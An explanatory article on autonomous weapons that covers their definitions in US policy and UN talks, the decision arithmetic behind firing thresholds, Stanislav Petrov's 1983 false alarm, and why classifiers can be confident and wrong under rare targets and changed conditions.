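# Mistaken fire, escalation and trust when autonomous weapons replace human judgement

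## What is an autonomous weapon, and who decides to fire?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Such weapons predate modern artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and some tanks carry a smaller version to stop rockets. In the 2020s, software became good enough at recognising objects in camera images for a cheap drone to search for a truck, a fuel tank or a person where nobody has marked a target beforehand.

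Any armed force sometimes carries out mistaken engagements, which are attacks on people or objects it did not mean to attack, such as its own troops, an ally's aircraft or civilians. A person at the trigger can hesitate, ask a colleague or wait ten seconds for another look, but an autonomous weapon waits only if its designers or crew set it up to wait. A mistaken engagement may also escalate a conflict, because the state that is hit sees only a missile and has to guess whether the attack was intended. Much depends on how far crews and commanders trust the weapon, and on whether that trust matches what it can do in the conditions at hand.

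### One engagement, step by step

An air-defence battery near an airfield might have a radar, a control cabin with a small crew, and a set of missile launchers. Something appears at the edge of the radar's range. Armed forces divide what happens next in various ways, but seven steps cover it: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Machines already do most of the detection. Software filters radar echoes to remove birds, rain and hills, and shows the ones that pass on a screen. The crew chooses which sector to watch, and may hear by radio of something the radar missed. In the tracking step, the computer links successive echoes into one moving object with a speed, height and heading. A person with a grease pencil can do this for a few aircraft, but only the computer can keep up with dozens. It occasionally records one aircraft as two, or swaps the labels on two that cross.

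The crew then needs to know whether the object is a jet, a helicopter, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. A human operator classifies it from its flight path, their own experience and whatever else is going on that day. Older systems apply fixed rules to speed, height and angle of descent. Newer ones can run a model trained on examples. The model's answer comes with a confidence score, a number that people often read as the probability that the answer is right.

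Identification, which means establishing whose object it is, is a separate problem because both sides may fly the same type of aircraft. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio challenge and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the right coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the crew may have loaded yesterday's code, or the aircraft may be an airliner, which does not carry the military codes.

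Identifying something as an enemy therefore takes other evidence. Armed forces call this positive identification, which in US usage means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. The evidence may come from sight, the object's radar or radio emissions, its behaviour, or several of these together with IFF. A machine can gather and combine most of it, but people have to decide how much certainty is enough, either on the spot or in advance.

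The decision to fire is governed by rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when, where, against whom and with how much force it may act. Air-defence units compress these into short commands. Under "weapons tight" a crew may fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. If a crew knows only that an aircraft has failed to answer IFF, it may fire under the second command but not the first. A person weighs the track against these rules and can call headquarters or wait. A machine estimates the probability that the target is hostile and fires if that probability is above a set level, called the firing threshold.

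A crew member then presses a button or software fires the missile, though the crew may still be able to shut down the launcher or, with some missiles, destroy the missile in flight. The last step is assessment. The radar can show that the target has broken up, but not whether it was the right target, because friendly and enemy aircraft fall in the same way. The crew usually learns of a mistake from a wingman or from a unit that is missing an aircraft, and until then the battery may repeat the error.

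### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by whether the machine or an operator selects the targets. Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The class also covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

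A weapon can find, track and identify potential targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the missile, and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator chooses the target. That choice must be fairly specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a particular model. Homing missiles that lock on after launch are also semi-autonomous, although their users have to rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. Such a missile can therefore hit something that nobody chose if another vehicle drives into that view at the wrong moment.

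The definitions turn on the operator's part and make no mention of artificial intelligence. A gun from the 1970s with a handful of fixed rules can fall squarely inside the autonomous class, while a sophisticated image-recognition program falls outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the directive with its 2012 predecessor and noted that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so little seems to hang on the change. Nor did the older policy ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that it never used, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

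Decision-support systems differ from all of these weapons because they are software that recommends or ranks targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. They launch nothing themselves, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. But the distinction is becoming less clear. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the same doctrine, humans initiate actions in current practice. If software of that kind is connected to a launcher, the result is a supervised autonomous weapon under the directive's wording.

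CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the American definitions rather than replacing them. The American wording may change anyway, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

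States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Some definitions are broad enough to include land mines, which the US Directive 3000.09 excludes. France has favoured a very narrow one, limited to systems that can change their own rules of operation. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements after the September 2025 session of the convention's expert group.

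The group has since come closer. Its draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. The shared working description is not binding. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon.

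### Where the human judgement goes

People still decide a great deal in an autonomous engagement. They decide it earlier, and with less to go on.

Suppose the crew of the air-defence battery switches it to automatic mode. The computer then handles everything from detection to launch, so anything a careful operator might have weighed must already be in the system. Engineers chose, perhaps years before, which speeds and descent angles identify a missile and what the computer should do with a track that only partly fits. Officials judged how often the system could be wrong and still be worth fielding. The U.S. Department of Defense's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken engagements to an acceptable level, not removing the risk "by never engaging targets". A commander set the rules of engagement, and someone turned them into settings for sectors, target classes and the treatment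 of silent aircraft. The crew chose automatic mode, probably because it expected more missiles at once than people could handle one by one. The battery is a supervised autonomous weapon because the crew can still watch and stop it, though a few seconds of supervision may achieve little.

A loitering munition involves the same decisions, spread over more time and a larger area. It is a small drone with a warhead that circles until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives into it. If an operator watches the video and picks the target, the munition is semi-autonomous. If the software picks the target and the operator can only call off the attack, it is a supervised autonomous weapon. Without a radio link, nobody supervises it, and the last human decision is the order to launch, which sets the area, the duration and the kinds of object to attack. Under the draft by the GGE on LAWS,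 setting target parameters in advance does not by itself stop a weapon from counting as autonomous.

The person who gives that launch order knows much less than the battery's crew. The crew watches live radar of airspace where somebody is supposed to know which friendly aircraft are flying. The launching unit has to guess what will be on a road half an hour later, when a bus may have pulled in beside the truck. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a related point at the Geneva weapons talks in November 2026. According to an Associated Press story on WFTV, it said autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with a distinct trajectory. American policy also treats the two cases differently. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects from the senior review required for most other autonomous weapons.

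### What is in use in 2026

No one disputes that automatic guns on ships, active protection systems on tanks and missile-defence batteries with automatic modes have been in service for years, mostly against incoming objects. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV ran, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be true of the newer AI tools, but the old guns still meet the department's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

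Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used a more limited form of autonomy at scale. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes machine vision that locks on to a target an operator has chosen and takes over in the final stage of the attack. Under the American definitions, such weapons are semi-autonomous.

The best-documented claim that a drone chose its own target concerns a Russian Molniya that exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that nobody was steering it. According to Meduza, the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the half-dozen or so in the group emitted no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that struck was unencrypted,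 so experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator sent the drone to the gas station and that the software then picked the final target, perhaps the propane tanks.

This physical evidence is stronger than the evidence for the earlier claims, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) draws on the same newspaper investigation, so it adds no independent confirmation. The unqualified headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, goes somewhat beyond what outsiders can check.

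Whether the drone counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 also depends on how much the operator chose. If the operator chose the gas station and the software chose only the point of impact, a strict reader of the directive could call the drone semi-autonomous. It was autonomous if it would have dived at any propane tank it came across.

There is much less evidence for a Ukrainian test in 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported it on 10 June 2026, based on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked. Piloted drones inspected the site afterwards, and Tom's Hardware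 gives the count as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". It calls the interview with Kokhanovskyy the most compelling evidence yet that a machine has killed people at its own discretion. But he is the only source and makes drones himself, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. Ukraine's official policy is that it fields no such weapons, though Meduza reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

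An older allegation concerns Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that a Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition, had attacked people there, but whether it was choosing its own targets remains in dispute. WFTV reported that activists at the Geneva talks said autonomous weapons had been used in a few instances in conflict zones but not widely rolled out, which fits the record so far.

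That record may be incomplete because a drone without a data link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log, according to Small Wars Journal. An investigator then has little to work from except debris. In Zaporizhzhia there was more to examine because some of the drones failed to explode and the computer was not encrypted.

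## Why would a machine fire where a cautious person would wait?

An autonomous weapon estimates how likely a target is to be hostile and shoots if that estimate passes a threshold. Somebody has to choose the threshold and the options the software compares. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Even a weapon with good sensors can shoot too early if its designers let it choose only between firing and holding fire, when a person in the same position would have taken another look.

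### Where the threshold comes from

In a simple version of the air-defence example, the battery has one unidentified aircraft on its screen, which is hostile with probability p. Firing on an aircraft that is not hostile causes a loss W, and sparing a hostile one causes a loss H. Correct decisions cause no loss.

Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pH. Firing is the better choice when

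(1 − p)W < pH, which is the same as p > W/(W + H).

The fraction on the right is the firing threshold. If a mistaken engagement is as bad as letting a hostile aircraft through, W equals H and the threshold is 0.5, so the battery should fire at anything that is more likely hostile than not. If a mistaken engagement is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and at 99 times as bad it is 0.99. Only the ratio of W to H matters, so setting the threshold doesn't require putting an absolute value on a life, but someone must decide how many escaped bombers would be as bad as one downed airliner.

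Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold of t implies that W is t/(1 − t) times H. An engineer who picks a threshold of 0.8 because it gave good results in trials has decided, perhaps without noticing, that shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting four hostile ones through.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that these weapons carry out targeting rules people programmed beforehand and do not "decide" anything. On that view, W is always some person's estimate, even if nobody ever wrote it down. But several people contribute to that estimate, and each considers only some of the consequences. An engineer thinks about failures in testing, while a commander thinks about the troops nearby. Neither is well placed to judge what a foreign government would do if the battery shot down one of its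 aircraft.

The harm from a mistaken shot, W, should include any escalation that follows. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists unintended escalation in a crisis among the possible results of attacking the wrong target, alongside civilian casualties and the deaths of friendly troops. Even a small chance of very large harm can raise the threshold for firing considerably. Suppose a mistaken shot does direct harm H and has a 1% chance of starting fighting that would do 1,000 times as much harm. W is then 11H, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.92. These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with any confidence, but leaving escalation out of the calculation is still a choice to set its harm at zero.

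The right threshold also changes from day to day. A stray missile across a tense border could start a war in peacetime but might change little three months into one. A large incoming raid raises H, and a crew that insisted on near-certainty during one would be reckless. Headquarters can move a human crew from "weapons free" to "weapons tight" with a short radio message, but a threshold in software changes only if the designers gave someone a way to change it and that person remembers to do so.

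### The value of another look

In the formula, holding fire means letting the target go, but people more often wait to learn more. A fighter might fly close enough to see the target aircraft's markings, or the target might come within range of a better camera.

Suppose a second look would settle the aircraft's identity, but a hostile aircraft has probability s of striking before the battery gets that look. Waiting then causes a loss only if the aircraft is hostile and strikes first, so the expected loss from waiting is p × s × H.

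Let W and H both equal 1, with p at 0.8 and s at 0.1. Firing has an expected loss of 0.2, because there is a 20% chance of hitting the wrong aircraft. The expected loss is 0.8 for holding fire and 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, for waiting. A machine whose rule compares only firing and holding fire will fire, since 0.2 is less than 0.8. A cautious person waits, which has less than half the expected loss of firing. Even if both use the same evidence and give each mistake the same weight, they act differently because the machine's rule leaves out waiting, the best option here.

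Waiting stops being best when a hostile aircraft is likely enough to strike first. With these numbers, the cost of waiting reaches 0.2 when s is 0.25, and above that the battery should fire. In general, firing beats waiting when p > W/(W + sH). The possibility of a second look therefore raises the threshold, and raises it most when waiting is safe:

| Cost of a mistaken engagement | Threshold with no second look | Threshold if s = 0.5 | Threshold if s = 0.1 |
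|---|---|---|---|
| W = H | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| W = 9H | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.989 |
| W = 99H | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

A careful operator repeats this comparison. While the aircraft is far away, waiting ten more seconds carries almost no risk, so it makes sense to wait and look again. As the aircraft gets closer, s rises with each further wait, until the operator has to act on what is known.

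The example generously assumes that the second look is always right, that its only downside is the risk of being hit, and that the battery's own missile never misses. It also assumes that a hostile aircraft that strikes first does the same damage as one that the battery let go, and that there is only one target, which stays within reach. If the target might escape instead of attacking, s has to include that chance too. The most important assumption is that p is right, and a sensor or model can be badly wrong about p while its confidence score is high.

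Waiting can still be better than firing when the second look is imperfect. If that look gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, for friendly and hostile aircraft alike, the expected loss from waiting in the example rises from 0.08 to about 0.17, which is still below the expected loss from firing. Waiting loses its advantage when the look is wrong about 13% of the time. But a second look through the same sensor may repeat the first mistake, in which case the battery has taken the risk of waiting without gaining any information.

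The number of incoming missiles also affects how long a defender can wait. If thirty arrive together, then while the defender assesses one, the others get closer, so waiting can leave too little time to stop any of them.

Designers can include the option to wait. Software can compare the three losses faster than any person can, but it needs a sensor and an estimate of s, which depends on the enemy's intentions and the range of the enemy's weapons. The arithmetic shows how a weapon with a good estimate of p could still fire too early, but it is not evidence that any weapon in service has this flaw.

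### Stanislav Petrov and the doubtful sensor

A cautious person may also doubt the instrument that produced the estimate. In the best-known example, an officer working in nuclear early warning controlled no weapon and only had to say whether an alarm was genuine.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. He knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software, and worked regular shifts in the control room to stay familiar with it.

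That night a computer reported that a missile had taken off from the United States. Four more reports followed. Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike", and that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. But the operators could also look directly at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch.

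Petrov's other reasons came from outside the satellite data. He understood that an American first strike would be massive, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn, but he still thought a surprise attack unlikely. He also knew that Oko, which had formally entered service only the previous December, was prone to false alarms. The clarity of the alert also made him suspicious. He told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

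Several accounts add that radar operators saw no missiles, but this may have been weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning at best, while the satellites were meant to extend that to about 30. The article's reprint in Peace Magazine, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), adds from an interview with Petrov that he made up his mind less than five minutes after the alert began. If these times are right, he decided before the radars could have seen any missiles from Montana.

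Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. He told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure, and that 23 minutes passed before he knew nothing had happened. He later put the odds at 50-50.

The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the missile base in Montana and the sun were lined up, close to the autumn equinox. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled the glow of rocket exhaust. The system's designers had picked a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light. Forden's team call their explanation a guess, but it fits Podvig's account of the official investigation, which apparently found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

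Historians disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The BBC's article says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, although it also describes his call to headquarters. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote that he "took no action". In his later paper, Podvig writes that Petrov did report his judgement that the alarm was false, and that the alarm had probably already passed automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, and his contribution was to tell them that it was false.

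It is also doubtful that he prevented a nuclear war. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, says that an officer who simply trusted the system could have brought about "worldwide thermonuclear war", but Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". The Soviet command system technically allowed a launch on warning data alone, but Podvig calls that option extremely risky for the Soviet Union, which planned to wait for proof of an attack. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no sign that it was considering acting on this one. His detailed account of the procedures makes the popular version hard to believe, though he relies heavily on memoirs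 and interviews because few documents are available.

Whichever version is right, Petrov's reasoning shows why a person might wait when a machine would fire. Suppose that a computer puts the probability of an attack at 0.99, and that an officer thinks there is an even chance that something has fooled the sensor. If nothing has fooled it, the officer accepts the 0.99. If something has, the report is no evidence of an attack, and the probability is close to zero, as on any ordinary night. The officer's own estimate of the probability of an attack is therefore about 0.5. If the threshold for firing is 0.9, a machine that takes the computer's figure at face value would fire, and the officer would not.

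A fixed threshold doesn't allow for such doubt unless designers build it in. They can require two independent sensors to agree, and the Soviet Union apparently moved in that direction in 1984, when it began dedicating a satellite in a different orbit to watching the same missile fields from a second angle. They can also program some of Petrov's background knowledge, such as by treating a report of only five missiles as suspicious. But somebody has to think of each safeguard in advance, and the false signal passed all 28 or 29 checks that Oko already had.

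Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems, unlike people, cannot "step outside their instructions" and use common sense. He allowed that a much more general AI might one day take account of the wider situation, but expected it to bring more serious problems of its own. An autonomous system's work is also hard to check. Petrov worked on his system's algorithms for a living, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) observes that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be certain that they are correct.

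A person may also fail to doubt a false alarm. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that one of them would have raised the alarm. But Podvig's paper reports that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks Soviet operators' low opinion of their warning equipment helped them dismiss false alarms. Kania worries that people used to relying on algorithms will be less willing to question them.

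### A machine that need not protect itself

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could be more patient than people. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching figure may fire out of fear of dying. A robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. Arkin says this removes the need for a "'shoot first, ask-questions later' approach". He also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to be free of emotions that cloud judgement.

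The formula supports his point about self-protection. H includes the soldier's own life, but when a robot replaces the soldier, that part of H falls to the price of the robot.

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint and does not slow down. Killing an innocent driver counts as a loss of 10, a dead soldier as 10, and a wrecked robot as 1. If the guard must choose between firing and holding, a soldier should fire when p, the probability that the driver is hostile, is above 0.5, and a robot should fire when p is above about 0.91. Now suppose that p is 0.8 and that a hostile driver has an even chance of striking before the guard gets a better look. The soldier's expected loss is 2 from firing and 4 from waiting, so the soldier fires. The robot's expected loss is 2 from firing but only 0.4 from waiting, so it should wait. It should wait even if a hostile driver were certain to strike first, because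 its expected loss from waiting would then be 0.8.

This is a real advantage, even if the robot is no better than the soldier at recognising a threat. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and controls fear and anger, when psychological research shows that danger and uncertainty badly distort people's judgement. How often people shoot the wrong target is a separate question, but not everyone with a weapon is as cautious as the person in these examples.

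Arkin's argument fails when the robot is protecting other people. If there is a barracks behind the checkpoint, H includes everyone asleep in it, and the fact that the robot need not protect itself hardly changes the calculation. The clearest case is a weapon that defends a crewed ship. Suppose a frigate has 200 people aboard and its radar shows something that could be an attacking aircraft or an airliner with 200 passengers. If only lives count, W and H are equal. Without a second look, the threshold is 0.5, as it would be for a human gunner, because the formula has no term for who or what fires. If p is 0.8 and an attacker has an even chance of striking before a second look, waiting loses twice as many lives on average as firing, so an automatic gun and a sailor should both fire.

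The weapons that have been autonomous longest, such as the automatic guns on ships, are mostly of this kind. They protect the people around them and have only seconds to act. Arkin's case applies better to an uncrewed vehicle on patrol with nobody nearby to defend. It applies in a different way to a loitering munition, which destroys itself when it attacks and so has no survival to protect. If the munition waits, the target may drive away or the battery may run down. If the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, H is large again.

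Even where a robot could take the risk of holding fire, it will do so only if the people who program it allow it to, and they may not share Arkin's priorities. A force with only a few expensive robots could decide that it cannot spare them and set H accordingly. The robot at the checkpoint would then fire about as readily as the soldier it replaced.

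## How can a sensor or model be sure and wrong?

The formula for the firing threshold assumes that p, the probability that a target is hostile, is known. In practice, sensors and software estimate p, and their estimate can be far too high even when nothing has broken. This can happen when hostile targets are rare, because even a very good classifier can then raise mostly false alarms.

### Rare targets and false alarms

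Suppose an air-defence battery follows 1,000 tracks, 10 of which are hostile. Its classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and only 2% of the others. That produces about 10 correct alarms and about 20 false ones from the 990 harmless tracks, so only one alarm in three is correct.

The 99% figure is the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags, though people may take it to mean that 99 out of 100 alarms are right. The crew needs to know what share of flagged tracks are hostile, which depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of hostile tracks among all tracks. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, as might happen in a large raid, the same classifier would raise 495 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be right. With only 10 hostile tracks, it would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of harmless tracks to about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be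 right.

Training can make a classifier overconfident. Examples of hostile tracks are scarce, so engineers may build training data in which half the tracks are hostile. In that data, 98% of the tracks that score 0.98 are hostile. On a quiet day, when one track in 100 is hostile, the classifier still gives its alarms a score of 0.98, but only a third of them are right. Engineers can correct the score if they know the base rate, but nobody knows it at the start of a war.

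### When a score of 0.95 means 70%

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match the share of its answers that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence score of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

Suppose a model gives each target in a group a 0.95 probability of being hostile, but only 70% of them are. A weapon with a firing threshold of 0.9 attacks them all, although a correct estimate would have stopped it. That threshold treats a mistaken attack as nine times as bad as sparing a hostile target. For every 100 such targets, the weapon attacks 30 that are not hostile, which by that standard is as bad as sparing 270 hostile ones. Holding fire would have spared only 70 hostile targets.

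To measure calibration, testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence score. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n is the total number of answers, n(b) is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average score. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

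Because ECE is an average, it can be low even when the answers that lead a weapon to fire are badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 950 of them score below the firing threshold and are perfectly calibrated. The other 50 have a score of 0.95 and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is only 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%, yet every shot the weapon fires is based on one of those 50 answers. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin, which is 25 percentage points here. A model with a low ECE can also be useless. In the air-defence example, a model that gave every track a 1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the crew distinguish hostile tracks from the rest.

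Guo's team found that the neural networks of 2017 were usually overconfident, although a 2005 study had found older, simpler ones well calibrated. On a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 16.53%. One likely reason is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still improve its measured fit by pushing its confidence scores closer to 1.

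The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and any number above 1 lowers the confidence scores. This cut the ECE to 1.26% without changing any of the network's answers. But the method works only if later images resemble those labelled examples, which nobody can guarantee in a war.

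### New conditions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion increased, both accuracy and calibration got worse for every method they tried. Temperature scaling worked well under slight distortion but much less well under heavy distortion, and in a test on advertising data it made the probabilities worse. They also gave images of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits. Most methods still gave confident answers, which had to be wrong because the network could only output digits.

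Later results are somewhat better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared many model designs and found that those best calibrated on familiar data were also best calibrated on shifted data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which larger models and more pretraining tended to improve calibration under shift, whereas Guo's team had found that larger networks were worse. But even the best available model can still be badly calibrated. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network tested on digits from a new source had an ECE of 16.2%, far higher than on digits from the sources it had trained on.

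Synthetic aperture radar, which forms an image of the ground by day or night and through cloud, provides evidence closer to battlefield conditions than photographs and digits do. For more than 25 years researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now identify about 99% of the images correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argued that MSTAR's ideal conditions could not show that the problem was solved, and introduced a larger dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes.

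Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested networks on images with the vehicles blanked out. On MSTAR, a network that saw only a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each image still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, when guessing would have scored 10%. The ground evidently looked different from one vehicle's images to the next, and the network had learned those differences. Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes from the newer dataset and tested them on three cluttered ones, where guessing among the 40 vehicles would score 2.5%:

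| What the network saw | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The background in the new scenes misled the network, which did better without it. Even a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images got only 16.8% of the whole images right.

The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and the vehicles in the table are civilian. Shaya also counted right and wrong answers without reporting confidence scores, so the experiment shows that accuracy can collapse but not how sure the network was.

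*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with confidence, in detectors that separate targets from clutter, the unwanted echoes from surfaces such as land and sea. It shows mathematically that a detector's average confidence tends to overstate its accuracy when conditions differ from the training data. Together, the two papers make it likely that a radar-guided weapon would have the same problem, although neither tested a weapon.

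### What goes wrong in the field

A classifier trained on 40 kinds of vehicle can only output one of those 40 unless its designers provide another option. Given an image of a combine harvester, which isn't one of the 40, it will output whichever kind looks most similar.

Shaya tested a milder version of this problem. The network's training images showed 30 vehicles from the angle used in the test, but showed the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised those ten 9.0% of the time and misidentified them as one of the 30 in 89.5% of cases. When none of the 40 vehicles had training images at the test angle, it did better, at 22.4%. The network seems to have used the angle itself as a sign that a vehicle was one of the 30. Its users might not have noticed anything wrong, because it still recognised most images of those 30.

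Weather and damage can change the appearance of objects that a model has learned to recognise. Snow hides a vehicle's outline, and a burnt-out truck has lost the parts that made it recognisable. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists moving parts, changes of pose, partial cover and jamming as further difficulties for radar systems. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that existing models that map land from combined optical and radar images tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas. Fixed rules can also fail in unusual cases, as when Patriot batteries classified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles in 2003.

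Some errors are hard to foresee. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which warns that battlefield data will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. In an October 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but it also marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can look out for such a mistake if tests reveal it. But if an infrared camera identifies a cluster of hot radiators as people, and nobody has seen that error before, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

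A good decoy makes a model confident and wrong because it has the features that distinguish the real target. The model gives it a high score, and that score may even be well calibrated for the training data if that data contained no decoys. A force can add known decoys to the training set, but its enemy can build new ones.

Old data can mislead a weapon even when the original identification was correct. If friendly troops capture an enemy truck after a drone has identified it, the drone's confidence score becomes poor evidence of who holds the truck. The software may still give that score full weight unless someone has set it to expire.

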